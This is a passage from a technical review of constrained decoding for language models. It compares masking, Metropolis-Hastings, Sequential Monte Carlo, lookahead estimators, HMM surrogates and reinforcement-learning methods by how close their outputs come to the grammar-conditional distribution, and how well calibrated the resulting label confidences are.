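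If the algorithm always cuts at the beginning, r(y | x) equals q(y), and the ratio in step 4 becomes w(y) / w(x), the ratio of the importance weights. In the label example, the chain always accepts a move from `technical_hardware` to `billing`, but accepts the reverse move with probability 0.05. The table shows how often the returned label is `technical_hardware`. The correct rate is 7%.

| Masked replies generated | One reply drawn by importance weight | Metropolis-Hastings with restarts |
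|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 38% | 37% |
| 5 | 15% | 13% |
| 10 | 9% | 7% |

Later cuts save computation but can be useless. If the algorithm cuts after `technical`, the mask forces `_hardware` again, so the proposal is the same as the current output. Only a cut before the label can lead to `billing`.

*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* proves that its algorithm produces only valid outputs, regardless of the number of steps. It also proves that the total variation distance from the target never increases with more steps and tends to zero, as long as the algorithm sometimes restarts from the beginning. The proof does not bound the distance after a fixed number of steps, such as ten.

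For a chain that always restarts, we can derive such a limit from the weights. A weight is at most 1, so from any state the chain moves to y with probability at least q(y) · w(y) = p(y), which equals Z_C · p*(y). Each step therefore multiplies the distance by at most 1 − Z_C. In the label example this factor is exactly 0.57, so ten steps remove more than 99% of the initial distance. If the model writes valid output only once in ten million attempts, the factor is so close to 1 that the limit guarantees almost nothing. The chain may still converge quickly if all valid outputs share the unlikely steps, because their weights are then similar.

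The chain was tested for ten steps with Llama 3.1 8B on the 36 program-writing and parsing problems of Park and colleagues. Compared with local masking, it reduced the KL divergence from the target by a factor of 2.1 with uniformly random cuts, 2.4 with cuts that favour positions where the model is uncertain, and 5.1 with restarts. These factors are geometric means over the problems, and they are rough because the researchers had to approximate the target using only the outputs that appeared in their runs. They also decoded with a top-p of 0.9, so the chain couldn't reach any output that top-p removes.

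The sampler also produced more useful files for testing software. A fuzzer, which looks for bugs by running a program on many variations of its input files, started from 100 generated files and ran for an hour. The figures are the share of the program's branches that the fuzzer reached.

| Files from | SQL database engine | XML parser |
|---|---|---|
| Local masking | 28.3% | 10.7% |
| Two steps | 30.0% | 12.1% |
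| Five steps | 32.7% | 12.6% |
| Ten steps | 33.7% | 12.8% |

These results are for cuts at uncertain positions, which reached the most branches. In the SQL test, the closer a variant was to the target, the lower its coverage, although the differences among the three variants were small. Moving towards the target still helped compared with local masking.

Each step requires up to one full generation, and the steps must run one after another unless every proposal is a restart. In a pilot by Özgü and colleagues, the sampler was 2.4 to 20 times slower per valid output than their own correction, which needs only one pass. Dang and colleagues argue that the token mask is a poor source of particles for SMC, and they reach the target with far fewer particles by using a better source.

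### Getting one answer and a confidence

The company needs a label and a probability to compare with its 90% threshold, but Metropolis-Hastings returns only a single reply. The company could run the chain many times and count the labels, but this takes many times the computation. If every proposal is a restart, it can instead reuse the rejected proposals, which are ordinary masked samples. The average of their weights and the first reply's weight estimates Z_C. Dividing the returned reply's raw probability by this estimate gives its approximate grammar-conditional probability. But this is the probability of the whole reply, including the exact wording of any summary.

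Importance sampling and SMC return a weighted set of replies. To estimate a label's probability, the company can add up the weights of all replies with that label and divide by the total weight of the set. Loula and colleagues add up weights this way for outputs that mean the same thing, and Tuccio and colleagues for identical outputs. If a free-text summary comes before the label, this estimate averages over many summaries, whereas the label's log-probability in a single reply depends on that reply's summary.

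Some applications discard this information. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues, 2026) uses SMC to make small models practise particular constructions with learners, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb ending in -ing. A 0.5-billion-parameter model used the required construction in up to 98% of its replies, compared with 58% without SMC. The method returns only the highest-weight particle, which is reasonable when nobody needs a confidence score. Tuccio and colleagues warn that this choice is arbitrary just after resampling, when all weights are equal, so they return the output with the highest total weight instead.

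Estimates from ten replies are too noisy for a strict threshold. In the label example, the true share of `billing` is 93%, which should pass a 90% threshold. The estimate exceeds 90% only if at most six of the ten replies say `technical_hardware`, which happens 62% of the time. The company would therefore send the same email to its staff on some runs and file it automatically on others. Just after resampling, ten particles can only give estimates in multiples of 10%.

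The weighted share may also be a poor indicator of whether the answer is right. Loula and colleagues measured the correlation between an answer's estimated probability and its score. With weights from the grammar alone, the correlation was 0.81 for database queries but only 0.14 for goals and 0.22 for molecules. With the additional checks and resampling, it rose to 0.79 for goals and 0.83 for molecules, so most of the useful information on those two tasks came from outside the grammar.

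If the reply contains only a label, the company can avoid sampling noise by scoring every permitted label with the unconstrained model. A weighted set of samples is worth the extra computation mainly when the reply also contains free text that affects the label.

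## Corrections that predict whether a token leads to a valid output

Corrections based on sampling repeat much of their work for every reply. A decoder can avoid this if it can estimate, before choosing a token, how likely the model is to finish with valid output after each option. It multiplies the raw probability of every allowed token by that token's estimate, rescales, and draws one token as usual:

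q̂(v | s) = p(v | s) · Φ̂(sv) / Σ_{u ∈ A_t} p(u | s) · Φ̂(su)

This is the exact next-token rule with an estimate Φ̂ in place of the true future validity Φ. It needs only one pass, and the output is still valid because tokens outside the mask keep a probability of zero.

The estimate changes the token probabilities only if it differs between tokens. In the example with the labels `billing` and `technical_hardware`, the model gives `technical` a probability of 0.6 and `billing` 0.4, and the true future validities are 0.05 and 1. Overall, 43% of the model's replies would be valid. If an estimator assigns 0.43 to both tokens, the factor cancels in the rescaling and `technical` keeps its 60%. Because only the ratio between the estimates matters, estimates of 0.025 and 0.5, which are half the true values, still give `technical` the correct probability of 7%.

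### How accurate the estimate has to be

Nie and colleagues prove a bound for one step. If every estimate is within δ of the true future validity, and the average future validity under local masking, Φ̄, is larger than δ, then the total variation distance from the target is at most

δ / (Φ̄ − δ)

Suppose the estimates in the label example are 0.09 and 0.96. Then δ is 0.04, Φ̄ is 0.43 and the bound is 0.10. The actual distance is 0.05, since `technical` gets 12% instead of 7%. Over a complete output, the errors from each step can add up.

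The bound is useful only if δ is less than half of Φ̄, since the distance can't exceed 1. If the model finishes with valid output once in 10,000 attempts, the estimates must be accurate to within 0.00005. Nie and colleagues therefore give a second bound based on relative error. If every estimate is within a fraction ε of the true value, the distance is at most ε / (1 − ε), however small the values are. With errors of up to 10%, this bound is about 0.11.

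### Looking ahead

Of the estimators that Nie and colleagues tested, the one that needs the least computation looks one token ahead. For each allowed token v, it uses the grammar engine to find which tokens could follow v, then adds up their probabilities. To avoid running the network again, it uses the probabilities from the current step, as if adding v would not change them. This shortcut fails in the label example. Only `_hardware` can follow `technical`, and only a closing quotation mark can follow `billing`. Neither makes sense as the start of a label, so both have almost no probability at the current step, and the ratio between two such small numbers is nearly meaningless.

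A version that needs more compute runs the model once for each candidate and uses the retained mass at the next step as the estimate. In the label example, this gives 0.05 and 1. These values are exact because nothing can go wrong after the next token. In general the estimate is too high, since it counts every allowed next token as certain to lead to valid output. If the tokenizer split the label into `technical`, `_` and `hardware`, one step of lookahead would not reveal the problem with `technical`.

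The decoder can estimate the probability that a candidate token leads to a valid output by having the unconstrained model randomly finish the text k times after that token and taking the share of valid results. With k = 8, there is a 66% chance that none of the continuations after `technical` is valid. The estimate is then zero, and the decoder can't write a label that should appear 7% of the time. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the model has to write k continuations for every allowed token at every step.

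A program can compute the exact values if it can list all valid strings. These values depend on the prompt, so the email company would have to recompute them for each email.

Nie and colleagues used a toy language model to compare the estimators on strings of balanced brackets up to 16 characters long. The table shows each estimator's distance from the target over 10,000 samples and the extra model calls it needs per position.

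| Estimator | Distance | Extra calls |
|---|---|---|
| None (local masking) | 0.418 | 0 |
| One step, current probabilities | 0.359 | 0 |
| One step, new probabilities | 0.290 | 1.4 |
| 4 random continuations | 0.047 | 43 |
| 8 random continuations | 0.018 | 86 |
| 64 random continuations | 0.036 | 692 |
| Exact | 0.014 | 0 |

The exact method's true distance is zero, so its measured distance of 0.014 is sampling noise. Some of the difference between 8 and 64 continuations is probably noise too, because each row comes from a single run. The first bound is uninformative for all the inexact methods here. Even with 64 continuations, the largest error in an estimate was 0.24, which gives a bound of 1.06.

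The version of one-step lookahead that needs no extra compute looks promising on brackets, but it gave worse results on three of four small JSON schemas. These distances also come from a toy model.

| Schema | Local masking | One step | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| status | 0.577 | 0.604 | below 0.001 |
| type and value | 0.247 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| action and target | 0.823 | 0.846 | 0.017 |
| method and path | 0.843 | 0.880 | 0.006 |

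In the three schemas that got worse, a single token radically changes what can come next, so the current probabilities are a poor guide to what follows. One-step lookahead also made results worse with a real model, Qwen3-8B, raising the average distance from 0.510 to 0.546 on 14 other small schemas.

Nie and colleagues also trained a small neural network to predict future validity from features such as the number of valid branches below a token, the token's probability and the one-step estimate. They trained it on exact values from three of the JSON schemas and tested it on the fourth. Combined with a rule that uses one-step lookahead where all branches look alike, the network gave an average distance of 0.326, compared with 0.584 for local masking. But on the 14 schemas with Qwen3-8B, a similar predictor only reduced the distance from 0.510 to 0.498. Apparently, the shape of the grammar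 is little help in predicting which valid strings a real model prefers.

Speed is less of an obstacle than accuracy. In a test with speculative decoding and the XGrammar engine, Qwen3-8B generated 87 tokens per second with local masking, 85 with lookahead that doesn't run the model again, and 61 with lookahead that does. Both lookahead versions scored only the four most likely candidates. The test did not measure whether lookahead brought the outputs closer to the target.

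### SHIM

Özgü and colleagues learn the estimate from the model's own successes and failures. Their method, SHIM, uses information that a grammar engine already keeps. Its predictor has three inputs:

- the parser state
- the lexer state, which records how far the text has got into an unfinished symbol
- the candidate token

The lexer state matters because a model's tokens often end in the middle of a grammar symbol. One of the paper's grammars has expressions such as `(bvand s t)`, and the model may write the operator `bvand` in several tokens. After `(`, `b` and `v`, the parser state is the same as it was after `(`, because no operator is complete yet. But the lexer state has already narrowed the operator to `bvand`, `bvlshr` or `bvor`, and a next token of `a`, `l` or `o` would determine which one it is.

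Training takes four steps:

1. Let the unconstrained model write 1,000 outputs for the grammar.
2. Run each output through the engine's parser and record one row per token, with the parser state, the lexer state and the token.
3. Label every row of an output 1 if the finished output is valid and 0 if it isn't.
4. Fit a logistic regression or a small neural network that predicts the label from the row.

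A good prediction of the label estimates future validity. For the email with the `technical_support` problem, about 600 of 1,000 outputs would contain `technical`, and about 30 of those would be valid. About 400 would contain `billing`, and all of those would be valid. The predictor would learn values of about 0.05 for `technical` and 1 for `billing` without anyone computing them exactly.

During generation, SHIM adds the logarithm of the prediction to each allowed token's logit before the softmax, which has the same effect as multiplying the token's probability by the prediction. Fitting takes at most five minutes, and the language model's weights don't change.

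Özgü and colleagues tested SHIM with Mistral-7B on 14 grammars for formulas about 4-bit numbers. The results are averages over the grammars, with KL divergence measured from the target.

| Method | KL divergence | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Local masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
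| SHIM, candidate token only | 0.129 | 2.45 |

With all its inputs, SHIM's divergence was four to five times lower than that of local masking and about ten times lower than ASAp's. The logistic regression was faster than masking, probably because it avoids choices that force a long, unnatural ending. It matched or improved on masking for 12 of the 14 grammars. Most of the improvement disappears if the predictor sees only the candidate token, so the parser and lexer states carry useful information.

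The divergence measures only part of the distortion. Özgü and colleagues drew 1,000 unconstrained outputs, kept the valid ones, and rescaled every method's probabilities over that set. The divergence therefore excludes any probability that a method puts on other valid outputs. Local masking tends to produce too many outputs that the model would rarely write, and these are the ones the sample is likely to miss.

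The evidence is much weaker on database queries. With logistic regression, SHIM improved on masking for three of four queries, but on the fourth, the only one that joined two tables, it raised the divergence from 0.251 to 0.375. The average divergence fell only from 0.203 to 0.195. The version that uses only the candidate token did far worse on some queries. Its divergence was 1.986 on one whose database has column names as similar as `Num_of_Audience` and `NumOfAudience`.

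SHIM kept its speed advantage on these queries. Its slowest version took 4.8 seconds per output, 1.24 times as long as masking, while ASAp averaged 80 seconds even after the researchers simplified one grammar for it. On the full grammar, ASAp needed about 84 minutes for a single sample. In a smaller comparison, CARS took 3.4 to 4.2 times as long as SHIM to return its first valid output and rejected 44% to 62% of its attempts. But CARS samples exactly from the target, so some users will think it worth the extra time.

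For the email company, the main problem is that SHIM doesn't use most of the text. When two emails lead to the same parser state, lexer state and candidate token, SHIM applies the same factor to both. Suppose 30% of the model's outputs with `technical` are valid across all emails. SHIM would then multiply the probability of `technical` by 0.3, even for the email where the right factor is 0.05. The chance of `technical_hardware` for that email would be 31%, which is better than the 60% under masking but still far from the correct 7%. The experiments appear to fit a separate predictor for each problem, so they don't show how well one predictor works across many prompts.

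SHIM also needs valid examples to learn from. If the model writes valid output once in a million attempts, 1,000 attempts will almost certainly produce none.

### Surrogate models that can be summed exactly

A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the language model and lets a program add up the probabilities of all valid continuations. The usual choice is a hidden Markov model (HMM). At each position, an HMM is in one of h hidden states. It moves to the next state with a probability that depends only on the current state, then emits a token with a probability that depends only on the new state. Its only record of the earlier text is the probability it assigns to each possible current state.

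*Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (2023) uses an HMM to make a language model include given keywords. Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, extended the approach to any constraint that a deterministic finite automaton can check. This is a finite-state machine in which each token leads to exactly one next state. Their system, Ctrl-G, first trains the HMM on text sampled from the language model. It then computes B_t(z, a), the probability that the HMM ends with valid text if it is in hidden state z and the automaton is in state a after t tokens. At the final position n, this is 1 if a is an accepting state and 0 otherwise. Earlier values follow by working backwards:

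B_t(z, a) = Σ_{z′} P(z′ | z) · Σ_v P(v | z′) · B_{t+1}(z′, a_v)

where a_v is the automaton's state after reading token v. The estimate for a prefix s is the average of B_t(z, a) over the hidden states, weighted by their probabilities given s:

Φ̂(s) = Σ_z P(z | s) · B_t(z, a)

The table of B values doesn't depend on the text so far, so the decoder computes it once for each constraint and maximum length. The language model still supplies the raw probability of each token, and the HMM only has to estimate how likely the token is to lead to a valid output. A rough surrogate can therefore help a lot. If the HMM estimates the probability of `_hardware` after `technical` as 0.10 instead of 0.05, the label `technical_hardware` comes out 13% of the time.

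Zhang and colleagues compare the two approaches on a sentence that must end with "in the park". The masking library Guidance attached the phrase to unrelated words, while Ctrl-G wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park". For a language model with 7 billion parameters, they trained an HMM with 32,768 hidden states and about 2 billion parameters on 5 million samples. Adding hidden states to make the surrogate more accurate quickly increases the computation, which grows with the square of their number.

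The surrogate's main error is that its predictions depend too little on context. In *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025) had an HMM trained on GPT-2 text predict the next word in a sentence about someone being fired "after just one". Its predictions were almost the same whether the person was a coach or an employee, although "season" is much more plausible for a coach. In the email example, such a surrogate might assign similar probabilities to `_support` and `_hardware` whatever the customer wrote.

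Yidou-Weng and colleagues reduce this error by predicting the hidden state from the language model's internal representation of the text. The rest of the HMM stays fixed, so the decoder can still reuse the table of B values. Compared with ordinary HMMs, this method lowered perplexity by about 10% to 15% on continuations and by 60% for the next token alone, but added 14% to the running time.

### Which constraints fit

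A finite automaton can represent a recursive schema only if the nesting is limited. Even without recursion, a deterministic automaton can be very large. Dang and colleagues give the example of a function call whose arguments are integers x1 to xn and y1 to yn, and which must include at least one complete pair. A deterministic automaton has to track which of the numbers have appeared, so its size grows exponentially with n. A nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states for a token, grows only linearly. For their SQL grammar, the nondeterministic version had about 32,000 states, and the attempt to build a deterministic one ran out of memory.

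A nondeterministic automaton may accept one string along several paths, which leads to the same double counting as an ambiguous grammar. In *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, Sun and Meel (2026) assign each string to a single path and estimate the sum from samples. They tested 500 keyword constraints with Gemma 4 E2B and had another model grade the text from 1 to 4.

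| Method | Constraints met | Average seconds | Quality of valid texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 45% | 1.0 | 2.70 |
| Local masking | 100% | 2.5 | 1.84 |
| Ctrl-G | 43% | 155.6 | 2.71 |
| Sun and Meel | 100% | 28.5 | 2.48 |

Ctrl-G failed whenever it ran out of memory or exceeded the 256-second limit, so its quality score covers mostly the easier constraints. In one sentence, local masking repeated "end" dozens of times before it met the constraint near the length limit.

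Sun and Meel prove that, with high probability, each estimate is within a chosen fraction ε of the HMM's exact value. For a whole output of n tokens, they bound the total variation distance from decoding with exact HMM values by n · ε. With their settings of 64 tokens and an ε of 0.1, the bound is 6.4, which guarantees nothing because this distance cannot exceed 1. The estimates were much more accurate in practice, with a largest error of 0.3% in the 232 cases they could check. They state that no guarantee covers the difference between the HMM and the language model. They also rule out context-free grammars for now, because the running time of the best known counting algorithm grows with the 57th power of the output length.

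### Correcting the surrogate's own errors

Importance weights can remove the error that a surrogate introduces. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (2024) draws samples from a simple local approximation that it can condition exactly on the constraint, then reweights them by how much the approximation differs from the language model. Dang and colleagues use an HMM to choose tokens in Sequential Monte Carlo and weight the particles by the language model's probabilities. With a poor surrogate, the method needs more particles but still converges to the same distribution as their number grows.

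Their results suggest that the surrogate helps little in a single pass. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with Llama 3.1 8B on JSON function calls, and the percentage of correct queries in an SQL test. The strict mask is their version that respects the length limit.

| Method | Function calls, 1 particle | Function calls, 16 particles | SQL, 1 particle | SQL, 8 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
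| Local masking | 66.4 | 69.7 | 59.8 | 67.2 |
| Strict mask | | | 59.0 | 69.0 |
| Strict mask and HMM | 66.5 | 71.6 | 56.2 | 69.1 |

With one particle, the HMM made no difference on function calls and lowered accuracy on SQL. With eight particles on SQL, nearly all of the gain came from the strict mask, which has no surrogate and took only 1.10 times as long as unconstrained decoding. The HMM versions took 3.1 to 10.2 times as long. Training is a smaller concern, since generating the samples took about two hours on one GPU and fitting the HMM took up to three more.

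### Training the model for the grammar

GrammarRL, the method of Tuccio and colleagues, changes the language model so that plain masking and greedy decoding give better answers. It keeps the original weights frozen and trains a small set of added weights by reinforcement learning, without labelled examples. For each input, the current model generates three masked samples and one output by beam search. The original model then scores each output by how likely it is given the input and by how well the input can be reconstructed from it. Training raises the probability of outputs that score better than the others in their group, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

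The scores use raw probabilities because masking and rescaling can make an output look likely even when the model reached it through very unlikely tokens. With rescaled probabilities, `technical_hardware` would receive a reward it shouldn't.

The table compares the original and trained versions of two Llama models under the same grammars. Scores are BLEU for sign-language glosses and F1 for the other tasks, all out of 100.

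| Task and model | Original, greedy | Original, beam search | GrammarRL, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glosses, 1B | 34.2 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
| Glosses, 8B | 61.1 | 63.2 | 75.4 |
| Research abstracts, 1B | 38.4 | 38.5 | 39.4 |
| Research abstracts, 8B | 47.8 | 51.2 | 56.0 |
| Names, 1B | 43.5 | 59.0 | 57.8 |
| Names, 8B | 75.2 | 85.7 | 78.7 |

GrammarRL beat greedy decoding of the original model in every case, with very large gains on glosses. On names, beam search with the original model beat GrammarRL. Tuccio and colleagues trained each version only once, so we don't know how much the results would vary between training runs. Each new grammar also requires new training.

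Unlike the other corrections, GrammarRL does not aim for the grammar-conditional distribution. In the label example, `billing` would earn the higher likelihood score, which would push the model towards it. The training isn't designed to stop at 93%, the share that the original model's probabilities imply. The log-probabilities would also come from a different model, so the company couldn't reuse a threshold it had chosen for the original.

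The two goals are compatible if the trained model is used only to propose outputs. Tuccio and colleagues suggest drawing samples from it for methods such as Sequential Monte Carlo. Each sample's importance weight would be its raw probability under the original model divided by its masked probability under the trained one, so the weighted samples would still represent the original model's distribution over valid outputs.

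## Measured calibration of constrained answers

For a short list of labels, a program can calculate the grammar-conditional distribution exactly by scoring every label in full and rescaling once. Rescaling at every token instead gives the local masking distribution. Both calculations use the same raw probabilities, so the program can test which gives better confidence scores without sampling noise.

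Cook and Song made this comparison with eleven open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models classified texts without seeing examples and without reasoning first. The five datasets have between 3 and 151 labels:

- FEVER: whether evidence supports a claim (3 labels)
- SST-5: the sentiment of film reviews (5)
- 20 Newsgroups: the topic of forum posts (20)
- Banking77: what a bank's customer wants (77)
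- CLINC150: what a user wants from a virtual assistant (151, including one for requests that fit no other label)

### Rules for scoring a label

Cook and Song arrange the labels in a tree with one token per node. At each node they compute the softmax over the whole vocabulary before applying the mask, so the tree contains raw log-probabilities. The tree also includes the tokens that end the answer, so the score of a label like `refund` excludes replies that continue to `refund_request`. For JSON, they supply the start of the object up to the label's opening quotation mark, so a low probability for the opening brace can't affect the scores.

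Most of their rules give each label y a score s(y) and convert the scores to probabilities with a softmax:

p̂(y) = exp(s(y)) / Σ exp(s(y′)), summed over all labels y′

The confidence is the probability of the top label. If ℓ_i is the raw log-probability of a label's i-th token and the label has n tokens, the scores are:

- total likelihood: s(y) = ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_n
- length normalisation: s(y) = (ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_n) / n
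- Google's length normalisation, from its translation system: s(y) = (ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_n) / ((5 + n) / 6)^0.6

Total likelihood rescales once over complete labels, so it gives the grammar-conditional distribution, leaving aside unusual ways of splitting a label into tokens. The "probability tree" rescales at each step and multiplies the results, which is local masking:

p̂(y) = Π_i p(t_i) / Σ_c p(c), where c runs over the tokens the tree allows at step i

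Each of the three scores also has a decision-only version, which skips every token that is the only one allowed.

The rules can disagree widely. In the example with `billing` and `technical_hardware`, the model gives `technical` a probability of 0.6, `_hardware` 0.05 after it, and `billing` 0.4. Counting only the labels' own tokens, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Probability of `technical_hardware` |
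|---|---|
| Total likelihood | 7% |
| Google's length normalisation | 9% |
| Length normalisation | 30% |
| Probability tree | 60% |
| Any decision-only score | 60% |

Decision-only scoring doesn't detect the problem because it skips `_hardware`, the forced token with the low raw probability. But it is faster because it needs 88% to 96% fewer decoding steps on the three largest label sets.

### Local and global rescaling compared

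On the real datasets, local masking and total likelihood performed almost identically. The table shows means over models and datasets.

| | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text, local masking | 72.3% | 0.763 | 0.223 | 0.232 |
| Plain text, total likelihood | 72.3% | 0.764 | 0.223 | 0.232 |
| JSON, local masking | 71.5% | 0.762 | 0.222 | 0.234 |
| JSON, total likelihood | 71.3% | 0.760 | 0.222 | 0.234 |

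The two ECE values differ by at most 0.001 in plain text and 0.005 in JSON for each of the nine models in these means, so the agreement isn't a product of averaging.

Both rules are badly overconfident. Gemma 4 31B chose the right label 80.1% of the time in plain text and had an ECE of 0.192. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was 99.3%. Assigning 100% to every answer would have given an only slightly worse ECE of 0.199. The model's AUROC was 0.76, so the small differences between its very high scores do help separate right answers from wrong ones. But a company that automatically files emails scored above 90% would file nearly all of them.

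The means exclude Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, and the two rules differ most on the 1B model. In JSON, its accuracy was 22.7% with local masking and 11.0% with total likelihood, and its AUROC was 0.537 and 0.461, respectively. Including both Llama models would widen the gap in mean JSON accuracy from 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points, in favour of local masking. Mean ECE would still be nearly equal, at 0.231 for local masking and 0.233 for total likelihood.

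The exact distribution therefore gave worse answers than the distorted one for this model. The forced tokens seem to be responsible, because decision-only total likelihood, which skips them, brought accuracy back to 23.0%. The pattern is the same but smaller for Gemma 4 E4B, where accuracy was 71.5% with local masking, 69.6% with total likelihood and 71.5% with the decision-only version. One possible cause is the closing punctuation. If a model would usually end the object differently after some labels, total likelihood lowers those labels' scores for a reason unrelated to their meaning.

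### Why the two rules agree

Local masking matches the grammar-conditional distribution when future validity is the same after every allowed token. Cook and Song didn't measure future validity, but their prompts probably kept it nearly equal across the allowed tokens. Each prompt lists the permitted labels and tells the model to reply with one of them, so a model that has started a label will almost always finish it, whichever label it is.

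The error counts support this explanation. Without constraints, greedy decoding produced unusable replies in 0.22% of cases for Gemma 4 E2B and 0.01% for Gemma 4 31B. The distance between the constrained and unconstrained distributions can't exceed the share of unconstrained samples that the mask would reject. Greedy replies are only a rough guide to that share, but it was probably very small for most of these models.

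The two rules will probably disagree when the prompt omits the labels or uses different names from the schema. In the `technical_hardware` example, the model gives a higher probability to a name that isn't in the schema. The rules may also disagree for very small models, which may start a listed label and finish it wrongly. A developer can check for disagreement by computing both rules from the same tree, which needs no additional model calls.

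The supplied JSON opening had a larger effect than the choice between local and global rescaling. Compared with letting Qwen3 14B write its own JSON, constrained JSON changed 7.5% of its SST-5 answers from wrong to right and 8.9% from right to wrong. In plain text, constraining the model on the same dataset didn't change whether any answer was right. This is probably because the fixed JSON opening differs in spacing or layout from what the model would have written, which changes the raw probabilities of the labels.

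### Other ways to get a confidence score

Cook and Song also tested several alternatives on the same datasets. These means again cover nine models.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked greedy decoding, always 100% confident | 72.3% | 0.500 | 0.277 |
| Total likelihood | 72.3% | 0.764 | 0.223 |
| Length normalisation | 72.3% | 0.759 | 0.213 |
| Length normalisation, decision-only | 72.3% | 0.754 | 0.185 |
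| Single-letter labels | 66.7% | 0.758 | 0.256 |
| Ten samples | 72.4% | 0.569 | 0.254 |
| P(True) | 72.4% | 0.741 | 0.227 |
| Stated percentage | 72.2% | 0.658 | 0.212 |
| Stated confidence on a verbal scale | 72.3% | 0.636 | 0.150 |

Length normalisation lowers ECE mainly because it flattens the distribution. Suppose two labels, each two tokens long, have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. Dividing their log-probabilities by two takes the square root of each probability, and after rescaling the top label has 0.81. This helps an overconfident model, but the amount of flattening depends on the number of tokens in the labels, not on the difficulty of the text. For Qwen 3.5 9B in plain text, total likelihood had an ECE of 0.138. Length normalisation over the decision tokens reduced it to 0.053, while normalisation over all tokens raised it to 0.328, presumably by flattening too much. By comparison,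 Jev 1.13.0, a commercial classifier trained for calibrated decisions, had an ECE of 0.086.

Length normalisation can also change the answer. A one-token label with probability 0.6 scores 0.6, but a four-token label with probability 0.2 scores 0.2^(1/4) = 0.67 and is chosen instead. With length normalisation, mean accuracy in JSON was only 68.1%, and Gemma 4 E4B fell to 50.8%. Counting only the decision tokens raised that model's accuracy to 71.3%.

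**Single-letter labels** avoid nearly all of the distortion from local masking, since the model chooses in one decoding step and has no label left to complete. They discriminate as well as full labels, but the model has to match each category to a letter, which lowers accuracy. The drop is much larger for small models. In plain text, accuracy fell from 63.9% to 54.5% for Gemma 4 E2B, but only from 80.1% to 79.5% for Gemma 4 31B.

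**Ten samples** gave confidence scores little better than claiming 100% every time. The model generates ten labels without a mask, and the share of the most common one is the confidence. Cook and Song sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the ratio between probabilities. A model with 0.8 on one label and 0.2 on another then chooses the first 94% of the time, and all ten samples agree in more than half of cases. A temperature of 1 would have preserved more of the model's uncertainty.

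**P(True)**, which prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is correct, came close to the label scores on both measures. It works on unconstrained answers but needs a second call, and it gives no probabilities for the other labels.

**Stated confidence** had the lowest ECE when the model wrote its JSON freely and chose one of five phrases, from "Not at all confident" (20%) to "Completely confident" (100%). However, its AUROC of 0.636 was significantly below that of the best method. A low ECE is easy to get if the stated number is near the model's accuracy, even if it hardly varies between answers. Cook and Song suggest that the verbal scale discriminates less well than stated percentages because it has fewer levels. But percentages only reached an AUROC of 0.658, so a finer scale alone probably wouldn't bring stated confidence close to the label scores. The verbal scale did worse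 on both measures when the confidence came before the label, with an ECE of 0.167 and an AUROC of 0.606.

All of these results use one prompt per method and dataset, so a different prompt could change the order of methods with similar scores.

### Probability on synonyms

Local and global rescaling can agree and still both be badly calibrated. They give the same result if every label is a single token and the model reliably ends its answer after each one, but both discard the probability of a label's synonyms. Suppose an email must be labelled `refund` or `billing`, and the model gives `refund` 0.10, `billing` 0.02 and `invoice` 0.30. The masked probability of `refund` is 0.83. If we count `invoice` towards `billing`, the probability of `refund` is 0.24.

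Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026), in *The Silent Vote*, try to recover this probability. They take the 50 most likely tokens before the mask and compare each one with every label, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. The label's probability is then proportional to

Σ_v p(v) · max(0, similarity(v, label) − 0.8)

so a token counts only if its similarity to the label is above 0.8. They tested two small models on GoEmotions, which has 28 overlapping emotion labels, and on Civil Comments, which covers toxic language. The table shows the results for Qwen3 1.7B.

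| | ECE, masked | ECE, with synonyms | AUROC, masked | AUROC, with synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions | 0.574 | 0.069 | 0.712 | 0.763 |
| Civil Comments | 0.482 | 0.108 | 0.784 | 0.882 |

The other model, Phi-4-mini, improved from 0.395 to 0.092 on Civil Comments. These changes are much larger than any difference between local and global rescaling in Cook and Song's study.

Synonyms may not explain the whole improvement. Spreading probability over related tokens also flattens the distribution, and Badhe and colleagues didn't compare their method with a masked distribution flattened by the same amount. The higher AUROC suggests that the synonyms add information. The models were still poor at the emotion task, where Qwen's macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights all classes equally, rose only from 0.229 to 0.267. The low ECE mostly means that the model stopped assigning high confidence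 to answers it often got wrong.

### Raw and rescaled letters

A label's raw probability falls when the model gives more probability to other text, so it might seem safer than the masked one. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tested this on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, science and maths. They had about 20 models answer with A, B, C or D and drew calibration plots, which show the accuracy at each level of confidence, for three conditions. These were a mask that allowed only the four letters, no mask but with the letters' probabilities rescaled, and no mask with raw probabilities.

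Rescaling the four answer letters' probabilities to sum to 1 improved calibration. Müller and colleagues found that the raw probabilities mostly reflected whether the model had understood the requested format, although they had thought these might express general uncertainty. With the prompt they chose, the letters' combined probability averaged 0.24 in base models, 0.99 in instruction-tuned models and 0.70 in reasoning models. With another prompt and the same questions, the average was 0.59 for base models and 0.36 for instruction-tuned ones. If a base model's answers with a rescaled confidence of 0.70 are right 70% of the time, their raw confidence of 0.17 (0.70 × 0.24) is far too low.

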